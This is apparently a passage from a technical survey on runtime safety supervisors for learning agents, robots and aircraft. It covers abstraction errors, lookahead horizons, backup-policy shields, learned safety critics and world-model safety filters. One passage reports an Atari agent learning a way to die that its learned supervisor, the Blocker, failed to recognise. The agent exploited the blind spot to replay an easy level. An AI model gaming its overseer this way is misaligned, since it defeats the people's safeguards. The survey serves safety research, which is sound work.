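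Real computers have finite memory, so in principle every question about them has a computable answer. However, a program with $m$ bits of memory has up to $2^m$ states, and Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right needs on the order of $2^m$ steps on some programs. For one kilobyte of memory, $2^m$ has 2,467 digits. A time limit helps only if it is short, because for some programs an always-correct checker takes about as long as running the program up to the limit. The practical question is therefore how many safe actions a supervisor has to refuse in order to finish in time.

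### Merging states

Engineers can shrink a model by merging similar states, which they call abstraction. Suppose they merge the car's ten distances from the wall into five pairs, 0–1, 2–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8–9, and keep the five speeds. This halves the number of states from 50 to 25.

The merged model is less precise. If the car is in the pair 2–3 and moves one cell, it ends up in the same pair or in the next one, depending on where it really was. Designers have to decide how the model treats this uncertainty, much as they had to decide what to assume about the gate attendant. A careless model counts an action as safe if either outcome is safe, and a conservative one only if both are. Running the procedure on the merged states gives:

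| Model | Irrecoverable states (of the original 50) | Hazardous actions allowed (of 26) | Safe actions blocked (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Careless merger | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| Conservative merger | 14 | 0 | 12 |

The last two columns count actions in the 40 states that are actually safe. For example, the careless model allows the hazardous acceleration from distance 5 at speed 2. This takes the car to distance 2, which the model merges with distance 3, where the car could still stop. The conservative model blocks this action, but it also blocks accelerating from distance 6 at speed 2. That would take the car to distance 3, where it could stop, but the conservative model treats harm as unavoidable from both merged distances.

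Both errors occur in practice. According to *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels*, most approximations of the inevitable collision states either are overly conservative or fail to guarantee safety. Where the supervisor blocks too many actions, designers can reduce the conservative error by splitting the pairs again. They get no such warning of the careless error, because the supervisor approves the action.

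In software, one wrong entry in a translation table can have the same effect. Gu and Zhu's supervisor doesn't see the full state of the computer. An interface translates each command into one of the actions in a small model. In their example, the interface translates a command to delete the production database into the action of deleting the staging database, which is only for testing. The proof that the model is safe remains correct, but the company loses its data. Gu and Zhu consider this interface the part most prone to error in practice.

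Merging states can also remove details that make a situation dangerous. Huck, Ledermann and Kröger (2021), in *Virtual Adversarial Humans finding Hazards in Robot Workplaces*, point out that fence positions and robot stopping times are hard to represent in abstract models of factory cells. They therefore searched detailed simulations for hazards, such as a worker reaching through a feed opening into the robot's path. Their virtual worker chose among 36 combined movements at each of eight steps, which gives about $2.8 \times 10^{12}$ possible sequences, of which a test run tried at most 320.

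The search learned to favour dangerous movements and found the planted hazard in 59 of 60 runs, while a random search found it in 53. Such a search is a good way to discover hazards that an abstract model leaves out. But a run that finds nothing doesn't show that the workplace is safe, since one of the 60 runs missed a hazard that was there.

### Splitting the system

Decomposition splits the problem into smaller ones without discarding details. If 60 yes-or-no facts fall into three independent groups of 20, a supervisor can calculate three safe sets, each from about a million states, instead of one from about $10^{18}$. The result is exact because nothing the agent does in one group affects its options in the others.

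Brenguier and colleagues divide the problem by kinds of damage, solve each part using only the facts that matter for it, and then keep the states that are safe in every part. They show that the remaining set can still include unsafe states. The parts usually share something, such as the agent's next action, so the agent may be able to avoid each kind of damage separately but not all of them together.

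When the car's designers count both crashing and standing still as damage, none of its 50 states is safe. If only crashes count, 40 states are safe. If only standing still counts, every state with a speed above zero is safe, whatever the distance to the wall, because the car can keep moving. Thirty states are safe in both of these calculations. A supervisor that only combined the two results would therefore miss every hazard that comes from the conflict between avoiding crashes and keeping moving.

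To fix this, Brenguier and colleagues start from the intersection and run the ordinary procedure on it with both kinds of damage. For the car, this removes all 30 states and gives the correct answer. The method still saves work when the separate parts eliminate many states with little computation, and it solved many of the benchmark circuits more efficiently than treating each circuit as a whole.

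Finer division is not always better. A larger part takes longer to solve, but solving it can reveal conflicts that do not appear when the smaller parts are solved separately. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017) describes a later version of the group's program, AbsSynthe, which merges some of the smaller parts back together before solving them.

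## How far ahead to look, and how a known escape route shortens the search

A supervisor that can't calculate the whole safe set in advance can still look ahead from the current state each time the agent proposes an action. This can save a lot of work, because a large system never visits most of its states. But the supervisor can examine only a finite number of steps, called its horizon, which limits the hazards it can find.

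### What a limited horizon gets wrong

The first error is that the supervisor misses a hazard if the damage lies beyond its horizon, as in the unfinished table for the car and the wall. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) point out in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* that a longer horizon doesn't solve this, because the chain of harmless-looking states before the damage can always be longer than the horizon.

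In physical systems, such chains can be very long. Suppose a robot in a long corridor can back away at 1 metre per second while a vehicle comes towards it at 1.1 metres per second. The gap closes by 10 centimetres per second, so they collide after 50 seconds if the gap is 5 metres and after 500 seconds if it is 50 metres. The automated wheelchair tested in Ulm accepted velocities that would lead to a collision only after a set time. Fraichard concedes that one of his planners, for a car among moving obstacles, also looked only a limited time ahead to save computation.

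Looking further ahead leads to the second error because predictions get worse with distance. A learned transition model predicts one step, then predicts the next from its own output. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) explain in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* that these outputs may soon be unlike anything in the training data, which makes later predictions even worse. If each step enlarges the error by 20%, a 1-centimetre error grows to 6 centimetres after 10 steps and to 91 metres after 50. The supervisor may then miss hazards or block harmless actions.

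A longer horizon also takes more computation. With $b$ actions available at each step, there are up to $b^H$ sequences of $H$ steps, so ten actions over ten steps give $10^{10}$. A computer that checked a million sequences per second would need almost three hours to check them all. The supervisor can often approve a safe action much sooner, because it needs to find only one harmless sequence. To establish that an action is hazardous, though, it has to show that every sequence leads to harm, so hazardous actions take the longest to check. Merging sequences that pass through the same state shortens the search only if many sequences share states.

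### When damage follows quickly

A short horizon is enough if damage always follows soon after it becomes unavoidable, as it does for a car among stationary obstacles. Like Tan and colleagues, Thomas and colleagues assume that from every irrecoverable state, damage occurs within a fixed number of steps, $H^*$, whatever the agent does. The designers have to list the damage states, but they don't need to know which states are irrecoverable.

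Thomas and colleagues use the assumption to train an agent, rather than to block its actions. In their theoretical model, an agent that reaches a damage state stays there and loses $C$ points at every step from then on. If $C$ is large enough, the policy that earns the most points never takes a hazardous action. The condition is

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max},$$

where $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards per step and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step.

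The proof compares the best possible result of a hazardous action with the worst possible result of a safe one. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $H^* = 10$, a hazardous action brings at best ten steps of reward 1, worth 9.6 after discounting, followed by the penalty forever, worth $-90.4\,C$. A safe action brings at worst a reward of 0 forever, so it is better whenever $C$ exceeds 9.6/90.4, or about 0.11.

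The required penalty $C$ grows exponentially with $H^*$, because discounting makes distant penalties count for less. $C$ must exceed 1.7 at 100 steps and about 151 at 500 steps. Beyond that, the minimum doubles roughly every 69 steps.

If the designers guess too low, the agent has a reason to accept damage. Suppose they assume 10 steps and set $C$ just above 0.11, but one route gives a reward of 1 per step for 500 steps before the damage occurs. After discounting, the agent earns 99.3 points on this route and loses less than 0.1 to the later penalty, so it prefers the route to any safe alternative that gives less than about 0.99 per step. Designers could set a huge penalty as a precaution, but in the experiments larger penalties slowed learning as well as reducing violations.

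This calculation assumes a perfect transition model. When the model is imperfect, Thomas and colleagues have it predict a set of possible next states, and they value each action by the worst state in the set. If the true next state is always in the set and some action has a value of at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, then the agent's preferred action is safe. Far from the training data, the set has to be large to contain the true next state, so often no action will reach that value and the theorem does not apply.

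They tested a practical version on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. The robots earned rewards for moving forward. For three of them a violation meant falling over, and for the cheetah it meant touching the ground with its head. The program predicted 10 steps ahead, which worked slightly better than 5. Over five runs per robot, it earned similar or higher rewards than four safe-learning methods that don't use a transition model, with a fraction of their violations, though the robots still had accidents while learning. Unlike the theorem, the program averaged over the predictions of several learned models, because using the worst one made the agent too cautious to explore.

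A robot that has lost its balance hits the ground almost at once, so these tests suit the assumption well. But a drone that flies too far out to sea to return may have 20 minutes of battery left. At ten decisions per second, that is 12,000 steps, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the formula requires a penalty above $10^{52}$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9999 lowers that threshold to about 2.3, but the model still has to predict 12,000 steps unless the designers use longer steps. In the corridor with the faster vehicle, no finite $H^*$ exists if the gap can be arbitrarily large.

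Chance events cause a different problem. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues sketch a version in which an action counts as irrecoverable if the risk of damage is at least $p$ under every policy. They assume that damage then occurs within $H$ steps with probability at least $q$. A suitable penalty exists only if $q\gamma^H$ is greater than $p$, but they note that $q$ can't exceed $p$, so the condition can't be met. This makes sense because an action with a risk just above $p$ is hardly more dangerous than one with a risk just below it, and a slightly higher reward can make up the difference. They left experiments on such systems for later work.

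### A robot with a one-second window

*WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a supervisor for robot arms that looks about one second ahead. The robot's policy proposes 16 commands at a time, which take roughly 0.96 seconds in simulation. The policy's video model predicts what the cameras will show after the robot carries out the commands. A small neural network called Safe-Guard then gives the proposal a risk score, based on the current images, the robot's position, the commands and the predicted images. If the score is too high, the robot moves back towards the point where it began its last approved set of commands, and the policy tries again. After three rejections in a row, the robot stops.

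To train Safe-Guard, the researchers altered demonstrations of household-style tasks, for example by aiming the gripper into the table or opening it slightly while it carried an object. They ran the altered commands, mostly in simulation, and labelled about 25,000 examples by whether the commands caused a collision, a fall or another listed event. Each label therefore depends on what happened within the window or shortly after a release, rather than on whether the robot could still have avoided harm when the window ended.

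On 1,352 new examples, Safe-Guard detected 567 of 613 hazards (92.5%) and raised false alarms on 60 of 739 safe proposals (8.1%). On a separate set of 300 questions, its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hazards detected and the share of safe proposals accepted, was 94.2%, compared with 73.0% for the best of ten general-purpose AI models. When the researchers also provided predicted images, the labelling rules and worked examples, the best general model reached 81.0%, but these models typically took 21 to 48 seconds to answer. Safe-Guard and the video prediction together add 32 milliseconds, which fits within the one-second window.

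The researchers then let the robot work under supervision in 400 simulated trials of four tasks. Without Safe-Guard, a hazardous event occurred in 108 trials, and with it in 43. The robot also completed slightly more tasks with Safe-Guard. About four in five rejections were false alarms, which is tolerable here because a needless retreat takes little more than a second. On four tasks that Safe-Guard had not been trained on, the proportion of hazardous trials fell less, from 29.8% to 17.3%.

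The remaining accidents show how much the short window matters. An earlier version of Safe-Guard left 39 hazardous trials out of 400. The researchers replayed each one to find the cause and checked whether it would still have happened if the robot had held still. In 12 trials it would have, so commands Safe-Guard approved earlier had already set up the accident. In nine of these, an object lost its support, as when a badly placed object tips over after the robot lets go. Another 22 accidents were ordinary detection errors, two began during a retreat or stop, and three remained unexplained.

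Better detection within the same window would not remove the 12. In a smaller test, the researchers simulated a perfect detector that rejected exactly the proposals whose replay showed a hazard, and 3 of 80 trials in randomised scenes still ended in a hazard. Looking further ahead might catch such cases, but the video model's predictions for a real robot blur beyond about 0.3 seconds. Even the blurred images helped. In 60 staged situations on the real robot, hazards fell from 43 without supervision to 13 with a version without predicted images, and to 6 with the full system.

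### One escape route is enough

The exhaustive search takes a lot of computation because it considers every policy the agent might follow after the proposed action. But to allow the action, the supervisor only has to find one policy that avoids damage from then on. Designers can choose a backup policy, such as "brake to a stop", in advance. With ten actions and a horizon of ten steps, the supervisor predicts one sequence after the proposed action instead of up to $10^{10}$.

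Let $R$ be the set of states from which the backup policy avoids damage for ever. The supervisor allows action $a$ in state $s$ if the next state $f(s,a)$ is in $R$. Otherwise it carries out the backup policy's action instead. Miller and colleagues prove by induction that this keeps the system safe:

1. The system starts in $R$.
2. Suppose it is still in $R$ after some number of steps. If the supervisor allows the agent's next action, the system stays in $R$, because that was the condition for allowing it. If the supervisor uses the backup policy instead, the system also stays in $R$, because a policy that avoids damage for ever from one state must also do so from the state it reaches next.
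3. The system is therefore in $R$ after every step, and $R$ contains no damage states.

The proof assumes that the transition model is correct and that the backup policy works whatever the surroundings do. It holds for any agent, including one that acts at random or tries to cause damage.

A supervisor can check that a policy will keep the system safe forever by looking a finite number of steps ahead, if the policy soon brings the system to a safe condition that it can maintain, such as standing still off the road. Goodall (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, requires the backup policy to bring the system, within $N$ steps and without damage on the way, into a region where the policy can keep it indefinitely.

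A short horizon causes a supervisor that looks for damage to miss hazards, but it causes one that looks for a completed escape to block more actions, because it hasn't yet found the way back to safety. For example, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 1.7 seconds to stop from 50 km/h. If its supervisor looks only one second ahead and requires a complete stop within that time, it limits the car to 29 km/h. Goodall notes that the choice of $N$ doesn't affect the safety proof, only the computing time and how restrictive the supervisor is.

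Goodall's supervisor also learns its transition model while running. It uses Gaussian processes, a statistical method that gives a measure of uncertainty with each prediction, and allows an action if the escape would be likely enough to succeed. The designers divide a total risk among the steps, as in the earlier 1,000-step mission. If the system runs indefinitely, the risk allowed per step has to shrink towards zero, so the supervisor keeps getting stricter. The guarantee also requires the designers to supply a working backup policy and its safe region at the start, which can be the hardest part for an unfamiliar system.

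When a backup policy provides safety, designers can use lookahead to improve performance. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a supervisor that intervenes only at the last moment can leave a robot oscillating at the edge of the safe region or stuck before it reaches its goal. Their supervisor checks whether the agent's plan would need correcting within the next $N$ steps. If so, it simulates alternatives, including its own future interventions, and chooses the most promising. A one-step check against the backup policy still decides whether the chosen action is safe, so the robot remains protected even if the horizon is too short, though it may take a detour. In simple grid worlds, even short horizons could be enough to find the best path.

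### Safe actions that the shortcut blocks

A supervisor that relies on one escape route also blocks actions after which that route would fail but another policy would avoid harm. Suppose a car comes to a level crossing with no train in sight, and its backup policy is to brake to a stop. Braking on the rails would leave the car there until a train came, so the supervisor never lets it onto the crossing, even though driving across without stopping would be safe.

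Miller and colleagues construct the same situation with three states. The agent's controller alternates between two harmless states, but the backup policy would cause damage in one of them, so the supervisor never gives the agent control. If the agent earns 1 point for each step in control and discounts by 0.99 per step, it earns nothing under the supervisor, while the safe alternative is worth 100 points.

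The designers can add a second backup policy, "drive on until clear of the rails", and allow an action if either policy would work afterwards. The proof still holds as long as the supervisor uses a policy that works from the current state. Each additional policy requires one more prediction and may let the supervisor allow more safe actions. If the list included every possible policy, the supervisor would block only hazardous actions, but it would have to search exhaustively again. Sometimes one policy is enough. In the example of the car and the wall, braking is never worse than any other action, so checking that policy alone gives exactly the safe set.

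### A bank that needs only one order of repayment

Dijkstra's banker's algorithm is another case in which checking one kind of escape route is enough. Suppose a computer has 12 units of memory and three programs:

| Program | Holds now | May need in total | May still request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 7 |

Three units are free, which is enough for B to finish even if it requests everything it may need. B then returns all its memory, leaving 5 units free. A can finish next, leaving 10 free, and then C can finish. The order B, A, C is the backup policy. If necessary, the computer can complete the programs one at a time in this order while the others wait.

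Now C requests one unit. If the computer grants it, 2 units are free and C may still request 6 more. B can finish as before, but that leaves only 4 free units, while A may need 5 more and C may need 6 more. If both request their maximum before returning anything, neither can continue. The algorithm therefore makes C wait, although deadlock isn't certain, because A might finish with less than its maximum. Under the worst-case rule, the state after the grant would be irrecoverable because the computer can't make a program need less.

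The algorithm would grant the same single unit to A. B could still finish with the two remaining units, after which four would be free, the most A could still request. Granting A two units would leave one free, and no program would be guaranteed to finish. So the decision depends on which program makes the request as well as on how much memory is free.

With 20 programs there are about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, but the algorithm doesn't have to try them all. It looks for any program that can finish with the free memory, adds that program's memory to the free memory, and repeats. Finishing a program never reduces the free memory, so an early choice can't rule out a later one, and 210 comparisons are enough. In most systems, an early choice can rule out later ones. For example, a driver who turns left to avoid one obstacle may no longer be able to avoid the next.

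### Escape manoeuvres in aircraft

Fighter aircraft use the same principle to avoid flying into the ground. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, developed by the US Air Force, NASA and Lockheed Martin, continually predicts the escape path the aircraft would follow if it rolled level and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. The pilot keeps control until the path is about to touch the terrain, when the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre.

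A rough calculation shows how little time a diving aircraft can have to avoid the ground. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 200 metres per second loses 100 metres of height every second. If the pull-up curves its path at four times the acceleration of gravity, the radius is about 1,020 metres, and the aircraft loses about another 137 metres before it stops descending. Rolling the wings level before the pull-up takes additional time. At twice the speed, the same pull-up needs four times the height.

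The system waits so long because its designers ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing collisions. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The US Air Force began installing the system in its F-16s in 2014, and by the early 2020s credited it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive that followed. Accidents avoided in real flight are stronger evidence than a simulation can provide, but a count of saves doesn't include crashes that the system failed to prevent.

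A pull-up may not be the best escape for an aircraft that climbs slowly, so NASA engineers tested a version for small drones that also considers turning left or right. Adding these turns is like giving the car at the level crossing a second backup policy.

ACAS X, a family of systems developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration to prevent mid-air collisions, gives pilots instructions such as "climb" or "do not descend". It can change or strengthen an instruction as the encounter develops, so the first one doesn't have to prevent a collision by itself. Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues, who analysed the system with a theorem prover in the 2010s, therefore distinguish safe instructions from *safeable* ones. An instruction is safe if following it is enough to prevent a near collision, and safeable if a later instruction can still prevent one.

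For example, a gentle climb may not be enough to avoid the other aircraft, but it is safeable if the system can still order a steeper climb in time. A supervisor that required the first instruction to be enough on its own would often order a steep climb that later turned out to be unnecessary. The proofs assume limits on how quickly pilots respond and that the other aircraft keeps its course and rate of climb. Jeannin and colleagues compared their conditions with a version of the real system and found situations in which the system's advice violated those conditions.

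### Predicting one future or all of them

Many supervisors in use predict what the agent's controller will do over a fixed horizon and switch to the backup policy if the prediction includes damage. This is simpler than checking an escape route, but by the time damage appears within the horizon, the backup policy may no longer be able to prevent it.

Miller and colleagues compared two ways of making the prediction. Forward simulation runs the model from the estimated current state and checks the resulting paths. Reachability analysis calculates a region that contains every path consistent with the uncertainty about that state. In most of the tests, both methods switched to the backup policy when the prediction included damage. The researchers could calculate the states from which the backup policy works only for cruise control, so in that test they used those states instead of damage to decide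 when to switch.

In each test, one vehicle follows another without getting too close. An experimental controller drives unless the supervisor switches to the backup. The table covers three starting positions per scenario. "Closest call" is the shortest time to collision, and a negative value means a safety violation.

| Scenario | Method | Experimental controller in use | Closest call | Time per decision |
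|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | simulation | 66–70% | −0.58 s | 1 ms |
| | reachability | 12–19% | −19 s | 5–11 ms |
| Steering in a plane | simulation | 65–69% | 0.11 s | 7 ms |
| | reachability | 20–36% | 0.15 s | 38–40 ms |
| Steering with an obstacle | simulation | 51–52% | 0.03 s | 27–28 ms |
| | reachability | 76–78% | 0.03 s | 92–97 ms |
| Aircraft in three dimensions | simulation | 66% | 0.37 s | 361–375 ms |
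| | reachability | 65–66% | 0.48 s | 178–193 ms |

Forward simulation violated the safety distance from two of the three starting positions in cruise control. Reachability analysis violated it from one, even though it used the states from which the backup policy works. The induction proof rules this out if the car starts in such a state and the model is correct, so at least one of these conditions probably failed. The paper doesn't explain the result. In another 100 randomised trials per scenario, reachability analysis had no violations.

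Reachability analysis was much more restrictive than simulation in the first two scenarios, as expected of a method that accounts for every possible path. But it let the experimental controller run for longer than simulation did in the obstacle scenario, and the two methods hardly differed in the aircraft scenario. It was faster than simulation for the aircraft and slower in the other scenarios. So the results don't support a general rule that one method is safer and the other more permissive.

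Miller and colleagues' own method trains a neural network to decide when to switch. It had no violations in any of these tests, decided in 3 to 4 milliseconds, and kept the experimental controller in charge of the aircraft for 86 to 89% of the time. Its safety also depends on a large penalty for damage. For a deterministic system with $n$ states, they prove that a penalty of

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{\gamma^n(1-\gamma)}$$

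is enough to make the best switching rule safe, if a safe rule exists. With the discount factor of 0.995 used in training and a maximum reward of 1, a system with a million states would need a penalty with more than 2,000 digits. The researchers therefore replaced $n$ with the length of a training run, at most 400 steps, which reduces the penalty to about 1,485. The smaller penalty only covers damage within those 400 steps. Moreover, the theorem applies to the best possible rule, while training finds an approximation. The researchers kept only networks that had been safe in evaluation, so the case for trusting the network rests on those tests.

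## Learning to recognise hazards when no reliable model exists

Every method in the previous section used a transition model to predict what an action would lead to, but for many tasks nobody has one. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles by its closed end. If the arm pulls up too sharply, the sweets will soon fall out whatever it does next. It would be extremely difficult to write equations for a soft bag of loose sweets, so the supervisor has to learn from examples which movements are too sharp.

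Whether a hazard is foreseeable depends on the supervisor's model. In one test, Nakamura and colleagues trained a supervisor for a simulated car on data in which the car only drove straight or turned left. The supervisor then treated some states as irrecoverable even though a right turn would have avoided the obstacle.

Foreseeability also depends on what the supervisor can observe. If two situations produce the same observation, a supervisor that relies on that observation alone has to make the same decision in both. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) point out in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* that if an action is safe in one situation and hazardous in the other, any such supervisor will either miss the hazard or block the safe action. More training data doesn't help with this, though a better sensor might.

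### Predicting a set of outcomes

Luo and Ma's safety supervisor and the theoretical method of Thomas and colleagues both allow for an imperfect model by predicting a set of possible next states. This works as long as the set always contains the true next state.

Such a supervisor becomes more cautious as it moves away from its data. Suppose engineers have tested a car's brakes only at 50 km/h, where the car stopped in 12 metres, and they know that each additional km/h adds at most 1 metre. The supervisor has to allow for 22 metres at 60 km/h and 42 metres at 80 km/h. If the brakes really slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, it needs only 17 metres at 60 km/h and 31 metres at 80 km/h. A test at 80 km/h would remove most of the excess distance.

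But if the limit of 1 metre is wrong, for example because the road is icy, the true outcome can lie outside the set and the supervisor may approve a hazardous action. Designers therefore calibrate the model on data kept out of training, for example by enlarging the sets until they contain the true outcome in 95% of the held-out cases. With a small correction for the number of cases, a new outcome then has at least a 95% chance of falling inside its set, provided it comes from the same source as the calibration data. The guarantee doesn't cover situations unlike any in the data, where it is most needed.

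### Copying a human supervisor

A program can learn to recognise danger without learning a model, by copying the decisions of a person who recognises it. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried this with agents learning to play three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and penalised the agent. A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate these decisions and supervised the agent at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

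Nothing in an Atari game is catastrophic, so the researchers chose outcomes to forbid. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. Without a supervisor, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

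An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed because the agent found a way to die that the Blocker didn't recognise. The agent scored more easily on the first level than on the second, and dying at the right moment let it replay part of the first. After 16 million frames, it learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait for the coyote. An agent that benefits from catastrophes will, in effect, search for its supervisor's mistakes. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker let through one-twentieth as many deaths.

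Penalties without blocking worked less well, because the agents learned to avoid most catastrophes but never stopped causing them. In Pong, a trained agent's probability of choosing a forbidden move kept drifting between one in a billion and 30%, apparently because the agent forgot to avoid the move once it no longer made the mistake.

The main obstacle to using the method more widely was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

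$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of attempts that the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with such a careful agent, labelling would have taken about 110 days. The more careful the agent, the longer it takes to train its supervisor.

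Saunders and colleagues tested only catastrophes that the agent could still avoid at the last moment, so the human had to recognise an imminent catastrophe but didn't need any skill at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been a harder case, because the decisive mistake can come hundreds of frames earlier. The experiments therefore show that a network can learn to copy a check for immediate damage, but not whether it can learn to recognise states from which harm is unavoidable.

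Researchers have since worked on both problems. To collect enough examples of hazards, they now often cause them on purpose rather than wait for a careful agent to make mistakes. Shan and colleagues altered robot demonstrations so that the gripper hit the table, and Nakamura and colleagues recorded 150 demonstrations in which the arm spilled the Skittles. To recognise hazards well before the damage, many researchers train the supervisor on what happened after each action instead of on a person's judgement of it. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes two earlier programs of this kind, SQRL and Recovery RL, which learn a "safety critic" that predicts the probability of a future failure.

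### Learning a safety value function

Another option is to learn the safety value function, which exact reachability computes on a grid. A learning program instead improves its estimates one experience at a time.

The score of a state is the smallest margin the system will have if the agent does its best. That is either the present margin $\ell(s)$ or the smallest one later, so the score satisfies

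$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

A program can't rely on starting with a guess and applying this equation repeatedly. For a car parked 5 metres from a wall, the best action is to stay parked, and the equation becomes $V = \min\{5, V\}$. The correct score of 5 satisfies it, but so does every lower number, so a program that starts with a guess of −100 would keep that guess for ever.

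Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, solved this problem by adding a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the guess of −100 for the parked car becomes −98.95 after one update, and each further update removes 1% of the remaining error, so the score approaches 5. Any initial guesses converge to the same solution, because taking a minimum or a maximum never increases the largest difference between two sets of guesses, and multiplying by $\gamma$ shrinks it. *λ-Reachability* (2026), which applies the equation to humanoid robots, interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step.

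The supervisor allows an action if the score of the next state is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which in theory is zero. Otherwise it substitutes the action that leads to the highest score. Take again the car at distance 5 and speed 2, with the distance to the wall as the margin and −1 as the margin after a crash. The equation gives these scores for the state after each action:

| Action | Exact score | $\gamma = 0.99$ | $\gamma = 0.5$ |
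|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hold speed | 2 | 2.01 | 2.5 |
| Accelerate | −1 | −0.96 | 0.75 |

The supervisor correctly blocks the acceleration with $\gamma = 0.99$ but allows it with $\gamma = 0.5$, because the harmless-looking margins before the crash then outweigh the crash.

A discount close to 1 can cause the same error if the damage is far enough away. Suppose the margin is 1 until the damage occurs and −1 afterwards. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an irrecoverable state gets a positive score if the damage is 69 or more steps away, which is about seven seconds at ten decisions per second. Raising $\gamma$ reduces the error but slows learning. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes an equation that still has a single solution but does not move the boundary between safe and irrecoverable states. In numerical experiments,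 its results agreed closely with exact calculations.

Learned scores also contain ordinary estimation errors, which matter most at the boundary of the safe set. If a state's true score is 20 and its learned score is 12, the supervisor's decision doesn't change, but if the true score is −1 and the learned score is 1, the supervisor lets the agent into a state where it can no longer avoid harm. The agent may be at the boundary often, because a supervisor that steps in only at the last moment allows it to go there. Taking the maximum over actions also tends to select actions whose learned scores are too high.

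Designers can compensate for errors in the learned values by raising the threshold, but the supervisor then blocks more safe actions. Sue and colleagues prove that, for their version of the score, a threshold of zero is right if the learned values are perfect. In practice, they recommend raising it until the supervisor is cautious enough. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, reports that learning the scores takes many samples and that networks can forget what they learned earlier. Both problems make it hard to guarantee safety while the supervisor is still learning.

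### Supervisors that work from camera images

Nobody can write down the margin $\ell$ for the bag of Skittles. Nakamura and colleagues instead use a world model, which compresses each camera image into a list of numbers called a latent state and predicts how actions will change it. A classifier trained on labelled images identifies which latent states show a failure. A learning program then works out the safety scores using the world model's predictions, without causing any more real spills.

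A simulated block-lifting task shows the difference between damage and irrecoverable states. A robot had to lift a green block from between two red ones, which it could touch and tilt but not knock over. In one sequence it pushed too hard and the red blocks fell. The classifier detected the failure only in the last image, at step 28, when the blocks were lying down. The safety score was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

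The researchers could check the scores directly for a simulated car steering around an obstacle, because that case allows an exact calculation. The supervisor that used camera images wrongly labelled 0.3% of states as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The supervisor that learned from the car's true position and direction wrongly labelled 1.1% as safe and 0.8% as unsafe. From 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable, the image-based supervisor avoided it 240 times and the other supervisor 246 times.

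World models can also predict an escape that doesn't exist. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, trained a world model on data in which a car never entered a forbidden area. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove in, its images showed the car jumping to a safe place. A supervisor that relies on such predictions will approve driving into the area.

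One remedy is to train several prediction networks with different starting values. These networks tend to agree where there are plenty of data and disagree elsewhere. The supervisor treats strong disagreement as a failure, so it also avoids states from which the robot can't avoid entering unfamiliar territory. Calibration on held-out data sets the limit on disagreement. In a test with no failures in the training data, the supervisor recognised 95% of unsafe states, but only 43% when the limit was 0.3 too high.

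The table gives results for two simulated block-handling tasks. Nakamura and colleagues' lifting task had 50 trials per method. Seo and colleagues' task, in which a robot pulls the middle block out of a stack, had 1,000 trials.

| Task | Supervisor | Trials with a failure | Unfinished trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting | none | 36% | 0% |
| | SQRL, looser limit | 28% | 4% |
| | SQRL, stricter limit | 22% | 70% |
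| | latent safety score | 20% | 0% |
| Pulling out | none | 41% | 1% |
| | latent safety score | 30% | 1% |
| | latent safety score with disagreement limit | 20% | 8% |

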